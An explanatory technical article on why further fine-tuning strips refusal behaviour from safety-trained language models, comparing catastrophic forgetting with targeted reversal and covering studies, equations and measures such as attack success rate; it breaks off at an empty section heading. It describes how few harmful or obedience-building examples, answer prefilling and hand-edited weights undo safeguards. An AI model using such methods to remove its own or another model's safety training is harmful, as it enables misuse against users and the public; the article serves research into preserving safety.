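# Why fine-tuning removes safety behavior from language models: catastrophic forgetting or targeted reversal

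## Safety training and its loss under later fine-tuning

Developers who release large language models as assistants usually train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. When someone trains the finished model further on their own data, it often starts answering requests that it used to refuse, sometimes even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that the loss is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, a weakness of neural networks that psychologists described in the 1980s. The other is that further training specifically undoes the change that safety training made.

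### How a model comes to refuse

Below are typical responses, not transcripts, to the request "How do I forge a doctor's prescription?" at each stage of training.

Pretraining comes first. It adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, whose pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A model at this stage does not reliably answer questions. It continues the forgery question with text that could plausibly follow it on a web page, such as more questions of the same sort, a news story about a forger, or instructions.

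Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. A model with only this training will try to help with the forgery question like any other. Safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals or safe replies, after which the model declines the forgery question and may suggest talking to a doctor.

Developers often train safety and general abilities at the same time. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for post-training, mixed 110,983 safety and non-compliance prompts with mathematics, coding and general chat, out of 939,344 prompts in total, or about 12%. The mix for the Olmo 3 Instruct models had 110,295 such prompts out of 2,152,112, or about 5%. Both teams then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, and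 a round of reinforcement learning that drew heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. This mixing makes it harder to say what later training undoes, because no stage of these recipes trained only refusal.

Safety can decline even during post-training. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after supervised training, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end, while its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.2 to 87.6. The decline in safety was modest and happened while the developers were measuring safety at each stage.

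The large losses of safety behavior occur during later fine-tuning. Suppose a company trains the finished model on a few thousand school math problems to make a tutor. None of the problems mentions prescriptions or any kind of crime, but the tutor may still answer a question about how to forge a prescription.

### The mechanics of fine-tuning

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains to reproduce a demonstrated answer $y^*$ to a request $x$. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the quantity to minimize, the loss, as

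$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to each token of the demonstration, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model makes the demonstrated answer likely. The loss has no term for requests outside the dataset, so if the data include no harmful prompts, it does not reward the model for continuing to refuse them.

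Training lowers the loss through gradient steps, each of which moves the parameters a short distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. In its simplest form, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of the step. The batch size is the number of examples used in one step, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. A dataset of ten examples with a batch size of ten therefore gives one step per epoch.

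Learning rates vary widely between training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model trained on, used a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for two epochs of supervised training on an Olmo 3 base model. Its DPO stage used $1 \times 10^{-6}$, eighty times lower, with a batch size of 32.

Many practitioners fine-tune models with methods that train only a small number of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each chosen layer. The product of the two matrices is the change to that layer's weights. The rank sets the size of the matrices, which limits how complex the change can be. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested ranks of 16 and 64 in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, and note that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of a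 model's parameters.

### Measuring refusal

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge labels the model's answer to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful prompts and the bracket counts 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, the "attack" may be nothing more than a plainly worded request. The judge is normally another language model, and such judges make mistakes, particularly on garbled text.

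Evaluators also disagree about what counts as safe. Some check only whether the model refused. Others check whether the answer could do harm, so they would pass a reply that explained the legal penalties for forging a prescription but gave no method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two kinds of scores do not always agree, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do pharmacists spot a forged prescription?" A standard test, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones. Lambert and colleagues included similar contrasting prompts in training to keep Tülu 3 from refusing too much. Developers want models to learn to distinguish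 harmful requests from similar harmless ones, not just to refuse.

### The 2023 result

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) established the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They studied Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service. They wrote 330 harmful test instructions in 11 categories, based on the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share of answers with the worst grade.

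The researchers tried three kinds of fine-tuning data. The first was 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second was ten handwritten conversations that gave the assistant a new identity built around obedience and had it carry out harmless requests in that character. None of the ten contained toxic content, and the moderation tools they tried flagged none of them. The third was benign data: Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images.

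| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
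| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.)

The first row drew the most attention. Llama-2 trained on ten examples for five epochs with a batch size of ten, which is five gradient steps, and half of its answers to the test instructions then received the worst grade. The corresponding job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The training examples did not overlap with the test set, so ten or a hundred demonstrations had changed how the models responded to harmful requests in general, not just to the ones they had trained on.

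The benign rows show a much smaller effect, but a more puzzling one. Training used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128, so careless settings do not explain the result. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, but additional epochs did not reliably do so. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest, in both models and on all the benign datasets.

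The fine-tuned models kept their general abilities and even did slightly better on some tasks, so they had not broken down altogether. Adding 100 refusal examples to the 100 harmful examples in the fine-tuning data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Qi and colleagues suggested that the loss of safety after fine-tuning on benign data could come from catastrophic forgetting of the safety training or from a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but their experiments did not separate the two causes.

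### Catastrophic forgetting

Research on catastrophic forgetting goes back at least to 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones. Its performance fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the network's size, lowering or raising the learning rate, overtraining on the first set and freezing some of the connections, but none of these solved the problem satisfactorily. Training on both sets together did avoid it in their experiments. They called the effect catastrophic interference, and the name catastrophic forgetting came later.

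Forgetting happens because a network does not store each skill separately, and a single weight may contribute to many skills. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) explains that training on task B changes weights that mattered for an earlier task A, because B's loss does not measure performance on A. This explanation would apply to any task A, including addition, image recognition and refusal.

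Kirkpatrick and colleagues, then at DeepMind, also proposed a remedy. They reasoned that a large network has many parameter settings that solve task B, and that some of them probably lie close to the solution for task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, searches for one of these by adding a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$\text{total loss} = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i} F_i\,(a_i - \theta_i)^2$$

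The penalty grows as each parameter $\theta_i$ moves away from $a_i$, its value after task A. It grows faster for parameters with higher Fisher information $F_i$, which estimates how much performance on task A depends on that parameter. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one.

They tested the method on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the image pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. Under plain training, accuracy on the first task dropped once training on the second began. Holding all parameters equally close to their old values preserved more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. When the method held each parameter in proportion to its importance to the first task, the network learned the new task and kept the old one. They also tested it on a sequence of ten Atari games, where a total score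 of 10 meant at least human level on every game. An agent with plain training never scored above 1, while an agent trained with the new method could play several of the games.

Forgetting remains a practical concern for language models. Joshi and colleagues cite many reports of it after supervised fine-tuning, although their own experiments show that its severity depends heavily on the learning rate and batch size. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to safety, with safety training as task A and the customer's data as task B, and explicitly attributes the loss of refusals to catastrophic forgetting.

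### The fact to be explained

Later work has found the effect in newer models and with less data. The benign datasets used in 2023 contained thousands of examples, but Guo and colleagues found that attack success rates rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7% after training on only 100. Performance on knowledge tasks fell much less. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on grade-school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful data did. The effect is not universal. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics, science and reading tasks, safety generally fell during the first two epochs and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and one 4-billion-parameter model, which had been rather unsafe, ended up safer.

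Even with those exceptions, undoing much of a model's safety training takes far less data than the training itself. The open recipes use more than 100,000 safety prompts in supervised training alone, and Qi and colleagues estimated that the models they studied were trained on thousands or millions of safety examples. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid much of that training, and in some models so did fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples with no apparent connection to refusal.

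## The two explanations and what each predicts

Forgetting and targeted reversal can both produce the same result, such as a math-tutoring model that explains how to forge a prescription. The two explanations differ on how fine-tuning changed the model's parameters and on what else the model lost.

Much of the literature uses "forgetting" so loosely that the two explanations are compatible. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a model's accuracy on task A right after training on A, minus its accuracy on A after further training on task B. By that definition, any loss of refusal is forgetting, whatever caused it. The definition works well for measuring the loss but doesn't explain it, so the explanations below are defined more narrowly, by mechanism.

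### Three accounts of the loss

In catastrophic forgetting, fine-tuning weakens refusal because refusal depends on weights the new task changes. The content of the skill doesn't matter. Suppose the developers had also trained the model, at the same stage and with as many examples, to end every recipe with a joke. If that habit depended on the same weights to the same degree, fine-tuning on math tutoring would weaken it just as quickly. Forgetting also doesn't move the model toward any particular state, so the model may stop refusing without becoming any more like it was before safety training.

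In targeted reversal, fine-tuning specifically reverses the change that safety training made. The tutor would still follow instructions, keep to a requested format and reply in a chat style, but it would answer the forgery question like any other. Safety behavior would be lost while these other behaviors remain either because the change that produces refusal is unusually easy to cancel, or because ordinary training on helpful answers counteracts it.

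General reversion is a third possibility, in which the model moves back toward its pretrained behavior as a whole, and refusal declines along with instruction following, formatting and chat style. It is easy to confuse with targeted reversal because the model moves backward in both. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that the large early phases of training create dominant patterns of behavior, and that later phases, including alignment, are shallow departures from them. Further training then tends to move the model part of the way back. The paper applies the same idea to other behaviors, such as the return of capabilities that a model was trained to unlearn, and does not claim that the backward direction it measures is the only one that matters for safety. A closely related idea is that models are "elastic" and spring back toward pretraining.

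A single fine-tuning run could involve all three. The useful question is how much of the lost safety each one accounts for.

### Where the idea of reversal comes from

The idea grew out of research on what safety training does to a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small and fairly old text predictor, less toxic. Before training, they located vectors in its weights that make toxic words more likely when active. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Every parameter group had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The model had instead learned a small shift, spread over many layers, that kept its internal state out of the regions where the toxic vectors become active.

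To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied by ten the weights that control when seven of the toxic vectors activate. Toxicity went back up to 0.458 with no loss of fluency, so the training had bypassed the ability and left it in place. Because they edited the weights by hand, their experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not that later fine-tuning causes one. Toxic language in GPT-2 is also quite different from refusal in a modern assistant.

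Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied the safety change directly. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every input combined an operation with something to perform it on, as in "design a cycle" or "design a bomb". Neither half makes a request unsafe by itself, since asking for the history of bombs is fine. Safety training taught the models to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations, as a stand-in for refusal. The researchers then subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it:

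$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

This difference strongly affected how the models processed unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on how they processed safe ones. In intermediate models with weights $W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$, moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 mainly changed behavior on unsafe inputs. For models with supervised safety training, raising $\alpha$ above 1 increased resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) without hurting performance on safe inputs.

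Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 toward 0 is the purest case of targeted reversal, but the researchers again made this change themselves. Their main tests of how safety fails used jailbreaks, which change the prompt, not the weights. They found similar patterns in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but they compared pretrained models with chat models, so the difference included instruction tuning as well as safety training. The cleanest evidence for a separate safety change therefore comes from the artificial language.

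Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), a team that overlapped with the one behind the 2023 result, studied outputs instead of weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. This makes sense for a text predictor, because people who open with a refusal seldom go on to give instructions. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer had the opposite effect on the chat model, which then completed the answer harmfully 42.1% of the time.

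"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the pretrained and chat models token by token on harmful answers and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. It may explain why so little fine-tuning does so much damage, since a model only needs to change how it starts its answers to lose most of its refusals. When the chat model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for those first few tokens changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

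The researchers then added a constraint that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. With it, the rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. After fine-tuning on a benign dataset of dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model summarized almost as well as without the constraint. In Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the other model they tested, the benign datasets did almost no harm even without the constraint.

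Shallow alignment fits forgetting as well as it fits reversal, though it is often cited in support of reversal. It explains why a small change is enough to remove safety behavior, but not whether that change reverses the safety training, since any disturbance of the first few tokens could break refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of models trained on several tasks in a row, cites shallow alignment as the source of fragility and catastrophic forgetting as the risk, and treats the two as compatible. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) applies the idea of shallow alignment to tasks in general. Safety alignment also doesn't have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe answers between the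 20th and 100th tokens, compared with standard DPO.

Ordinary skills can also be lost in a way that looks like reversal. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps. The model still had the facts, because after one epoch of retraining on half of the old questions, it could answer the other half almost perfectly. Even when this retraining started from the end of the new task, accuracy on the other half recovered to 96%.

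Those first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training had, while later steps changed them in a different one. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the early steps mainly undid the earlier training. The overlap alone doesn't show which direction the weights moved, but the loss on the old questions rose sharply as the loss on the new ones fell, which fits their conclusion. The questions were about birthdays and birth cities, so reversal can also affect knowledge that has nothing to do with safety. Showing that fine-tuning moved a model backward is therefore not enough to establish targeted reversal, which also requires safety behavior to move back more than comparable skills do.

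### The effect of one gradient step

A short calculation shows how a step on one task changes the loss on another. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the safety loss, which is low when the model answers harmful requests safely, and let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the loss on the new data. One step of fine-tuning moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{\text{task}}$ is the gradient of the task loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the resulting change in safety loss:

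$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{task}}$$

In the slope term, $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the safety loss. The dot product $g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$ is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way, so a step that helps the new task also helps safety. When they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative, and the minus sign in front makes the term positive, which adds to the safety loss. Research on forgetting has long used this quantity. For instance, *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) compares gradients on new and past examples to see whether learning one helps or harms the other.

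In the curvature term, $H_{\text{safe}}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss. The $\top$ turns the column of numbers $g_{\text{task}}$ into a row so that the product is a single number. That number is large when the safety loss curves sharply upward in the direction of the step. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation approximates the same kind of term, using Fisher information in place of the full Hessian.

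When the gradients oppose each other and the step is small, the slope term dominates and the damage is linear in the learning rate. Halving the rate halves the damage. When the safety loss is at a minimum, its gradient is zero, the slope term vanishes and the damage is quadratic. Halving the rate then cuts the damage to a quarter. If the gradients oppose each other and the curvature term is positive, the two terms are equal at

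$$\eta^* = \frac{2\,|g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}|}{g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{task}}}$$

If the dot product were $-0.02$ and the denominator were 4, both invented values, the linear and quadratic terms would be the same size at a learning rate of 0.01. The linear term would be larger at lower rates and the quadratic term at higher ones.

The standard theory of forgetting starts from the quadratic case. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, assume that training on the first task has converged, which removes the slope term, and derive a bound:

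$$\text{forgetting} \lesssim \frac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the total movement of the weights during the second task and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the first task's loss. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) uses the same argument for language models. Ung and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B and found that two of their three safety tasks, judging toxic statements and answering questions without social bias, had markedly sharper minima than tests of science and common sense, and that sharper minima went with more forgetting. None of these tasks was refusal, but the result matters for the definitions, since ordinary forgetting can damage safety more than other skills simply because safety sits in a sharper minimum.

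High curvature alone is not enough to damage refusal, because a step also has to move the weights in a direction that refusal is sensitive to. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that the expected damage from a step in a random direction is proportional to $\eta^2/n$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $n$ is the number of parameters. If refusal is sensitive to only a few directions among billions, a random step will almost certainly miss them. So forgetting cannot just be random drift, and something about the new task has to direct its updates into weights that refusal uses.

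Linear damage corresponds only roughly to reversal, and quadratic damage only roughly to forgetting. Ordinary tasks can have opposed gradients too, and Zheng and colleagues found them at the start of their new question task. If safety training ended exactly at a minimum, even a step straight back along the safety change would at first cause quadratic damage. The scaling can show whether the new task pushes directly against refusal or damages it only as a side effect.

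Real assistants may well not be at a minimum of the safety loss. Developers mix safety data with other data, so training at best brings the gradient of the combined loss to zero. Suppose it stops at a point where $w\,g_{\text{safe}} + (1-w)\,g_{\text{help}} = 0$, with $w$ the weight on safety data and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient on helpful answers to harmless requests. Unless both gradients are zero, they then point in exactly opposite directions. Further training on data like the helpful part of the mix would weaken refusal, and small steps would raise the safety loss roughly in proportion to their size, even with no harmful examples. This is one way to formalize the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023. The experiment by Jain and colleagues also suggests that training can stop short of a safety minimum. If moving further along $\Delta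 W$ makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks, the model had not reached the minimum of the safety loss in that direction, at least for such prompts.

### Why the test weakens over many steps

The expansion describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Even if the first step starts at a minimum of the safety loss, it moves the model onto a slope, so the slope term is no longer zero for the second step.

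The effect of the number of steps also depends on the learning rate. If $T$ steps all point roughly the same way, the model moves a distance proportional to $\eta T$, and near a minimum the damage grows with $(\eta T)^2$. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would then leave the damage about the same. A fair comparison therefore has to hold something else fixed, such as how well the model has learned the new task.

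Springer and colleagues show that the curvature of the new task's loss can steer later training steps into directions that safety is sensitive to, even when the first step avoids them. Under their assumptions, damage in early training grows with at least the fourth power of training time. Once the weights have moved far enough, the approximation fails. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the bound of Mirzadeh and colleagues becomes uninformative in that case, although in its experiments sharper curvature still went with more forgetting.

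Two practical details make the two explanations harder still to tell apart. Most language-model training uses the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the gradient for each parameter, so the actual step is not $-\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$. Experiments also usually report attack success rates, not losses. As the safety loss rises smoothly, the attack success rate can stay flat for a while and then rise suddenly as more prompts tip from refusal to compliance, so a linear or quadratic pattern in the loss may not appear in the attack success rate.

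### A two-parameter example

Measuring the direction in which a model's parameters move can mislead, even though it seems like a more direct test. A toy example with invented numbers shows where. Suppose a model has two parameters, one controlling refusal and the other controlling instruction following. The base model is at (0, 0) and the aligned model is at (1, 1), so the alignment update is (1, 1) and its exact reverse is (−1, −1).

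| Fine-tuning update | Resulting model | Refusal lost | Instruction following lost | Share of alignment update undone | Cosine with its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0) | (0.2, 1) | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0.71 |
| (−0.4, −0.4) | (0.6, 0.6) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |

The share undone is calculated by projecting each update onto the reverse of the alignment update, (−1, −1). In both rows the dot product is 0.8, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the alignment update, gives 40%. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish the two updates, even though (−0.8, 0) is specific to refusal and (−0.4, −0.4) is general reversion. The cosine is even more misleading, because it is higher for general reversion.

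A low cosine does not rule out reversal either. Suppose the model has a third parameter that matters only for the new task, and the refusal-specific update becomes (−0.8, 0, 3). The model loses exactly as much refusal as before, but the cosine drops from 0.71 to 0.18 because most of the update now goes into learning the task.

If the alignment update is defined as the difference between a pretrained model and a finished assistant, it includes everything post-training changed. Movement back along this difference could therefore reflect either targeted reversal of safety training or general reversion toward the pretrained model. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a version of the model with instruction tuning but no safety training, or must test the other post-training skills directly.

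### What each account predicts

| | Catastrophic forgetting | Targeted reversal | General reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning rate** | Lower rates reduce damage steeply if the safety loss starts near a minimum, so a gentle run can learn the task and keep refusal | If the task pushes against refusal, damage falls only in step with the rate; for the same progress on the task, a lower rate helps little | Damage depends on how far the model moves back, and other post-training skills follow the same curve |
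| **Data** | Any task that changes weights refusal depends on can do damage, whatever its content | Data that reward compliance do the most damage, and neutral data do little | Most data do some damage, especially text that looks more like pretraining than chat |
| **Other post-training skills** | They decline too, depending on their overlap with the new task and the sharpness of their minima | They largely survive, even if the model learned them at the same stage | They decline together with refusal |
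| **Recency and amount of training** | A harmless skill with the same timing, amount of training and sensitivity disappears as easily | Refusal goes first even when matched skills had no more training and came no earlier | Behavior from late, brief stages goes first, whatever it is |
| **Relearning** | Fast if most of the mechanism is still in place, slow if the new task overwrote it | Fast after a partial reversal, but no faster than the first time after a complete one | As for targeted reversal, and retraining one skill may bring back others |

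The three accounts share several of these predictions. Each predicts more damage at higher learning rates. The damage can also depend on the choice of data under each account, including forgetting. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) held the first task constant and found that forgetting varied significantly with the second. Replaying refusals or limiting how far the weights move should help under all three accounts. The success of these remedies is therefore weak evidence about the cause, although some researchers take it as a sign of forgetting.

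The row on other skills separates the accounts best, provided the comparison is fair. Many studies compare refusal with knowledge of science or history, which the model learned mostly in pretraining and from far more text. If that knowledge survives and refusal does not, all three accounts can explain the result. The informative comparison is with a harmless behavior that the model learned at the same stage and from a similar amount of data, such as always answering in a certain format. If that behavior survives and refusal does not, the result supports targeted reversal, although a sharper minimum for refusal could also explain it.

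The speed at which a model relearns to refuse is hard to interpret without a comparison to a model that never had safety training. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten identity-changing examples, which lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This quick recovery suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse, whereas complete reversal would return it to its state before safety training, with no advantage in relearning. But a model that never had safety training might also learn quickly, since the pretrained Llama-2 needed only a few words of apology to behave safely.

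### Why harmful fine-tuning cannot settle the question

The most dramatic results come from training on harmful requests with compliant answers, and they are the least useful for choosing between the accounts. A model's probabilities for all possible answers to a request add up to one. Training it to give a compliant answer to the forgery question therefore takes probability away from other answers, mostly refusals, because a safety-trained model puts most of its probability there. The task gradient opposes the safety gradient by construction. Similarly, if McCloskey and Cohen had trained their network on wrong answers to addition problems it already knew, they could have learned nothing about interference from its later mistakes.

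The speed of the collapse needs no special explanation either, because a safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening words of a harmful answer, which makes its loss on them high and their gradients large. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured this high loss and these large gradients in the run that reached 87.9% in six steps. We should also expect the collapse to spread to new requests, since models usually generalize from their training examples.

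The survival of other skills does little to show which account is right. A compliant answer to a harmful request is usually fluent, well organized and responsive to the question, so training on such answers reinforces those skills while weakening refusal. All three accounts therefore predict a capable model that no longer refuses.

Harmless data have the same problem to a lesser degree. The ten identity-changing conversations directly rewarded obedience. Everyday instruction datasets such as Alpaca consist largely of requests that the assistant grants, which may also teach the model to comply. School math problems are closer to a neutral test, though they too contain no examples of refusal.

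## Mathematical models of how alignment is lost

Three theories derive the loss of safety from assumptions about data compression, the probability of a safe answer at each training step, and the curvature of the loss function, respectively. The mathematics of all three applies to any trained behavior, so none of them predicts by itself that fine-tuning will remove refusal but spare a harmless habit learned the same way.

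### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the idea that models are elastic. It starts from the link between prediction and compression. A predictor can compress text by using about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with predicted probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed data.

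One mathematical model of how alignment is lost represents a dataset as a tree of binary tokens. Each path through the tree is a possible answer, and its weight is that answer's share of the data. A language model of finite size captures the tree only down to a certain depth. The mathematical model treats training on several datasets as finding one code that compresses them all, with each dataset weighted in proportion to its size.

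The theorem concerns a large pretraining set $\mathcal{D}_1$, a small alignment set $\mathcal{D}_2$ and an even smaller set of new data $\mathcal{D}_3$. Let $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$. As the amount of new data grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalized compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues interpret a rise in either rate as worse compression. If the pretraining set is a million times larger, compression of the alignment data then worsens roughly a million times as fast. The proof assumes that the weights of the answers follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end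 to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness.

The factor $k$ also has a simpler source, which changes what the theorem implies. A model that compresses the old data as well as possible is at a minimum of their combined loss, so a tiny change to the model leaves that combined loss the same to first order:

$$k\,\Delta L_1 + \Delta L_2 \approx 0$$

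Here $\Delta L_1$ and $\Delta L_2$ are the changes in loss per example on the two old datasets. The change on the small dataset is $k$ times as large as the change on the large one and has the opposite sign, so loss rises on one dataset when it falls on the other. Ji and colleagues conclude that loss rises on both, but in their calculation for the large dataset they drop a term as big as the ones they keep.

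Suppose, as an invented example, that the pretraining data contain 900 answers, of which 10% are refusals, and the alignment data contain 100 answers, all refusals. The best single model for the combined data refuses 19% of the time. Adding ten compliant answers lowers that to 18.8%. The loss per alignment answer rises by 0.0100 and the loss per pretraining answer falls by 0.0011, a ratio of about nine, which matches the ratio of the dataset sizes. If the ten new answers had been refusals, the loss would have fallen on the alignment data and risen on the pretraining data. The smaller dataset is therefore more sensitive, as the theorem states, but whether its loss rises or falls depends on what the new data contain.

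The theorem also assumes that the model is trained on all three datasets at once, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and usually omits the old data. Its result depends on which dataset is smallest rather than on the order of training, so it is a poor model of catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense.

For a language model, forgetting the behavior with the least training data is largely the same as reverting toward pretraining, because pretraining uses far more data than all later training. Refusal would then disappear no faster than a harmless habit trained on the same number of examples.

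Dataset size could still explain why refusal is lost before other post-training skills. Ji and colleagues allow $\mathcal{D}_1$ to stand for the main goal of alignment and $\mathcal{D}_2$ for a secondary one. Refusal could be more fragile than general helpfulness only because safety prompts made up a small part of the training mix, as they did for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

### Resistance and rebound

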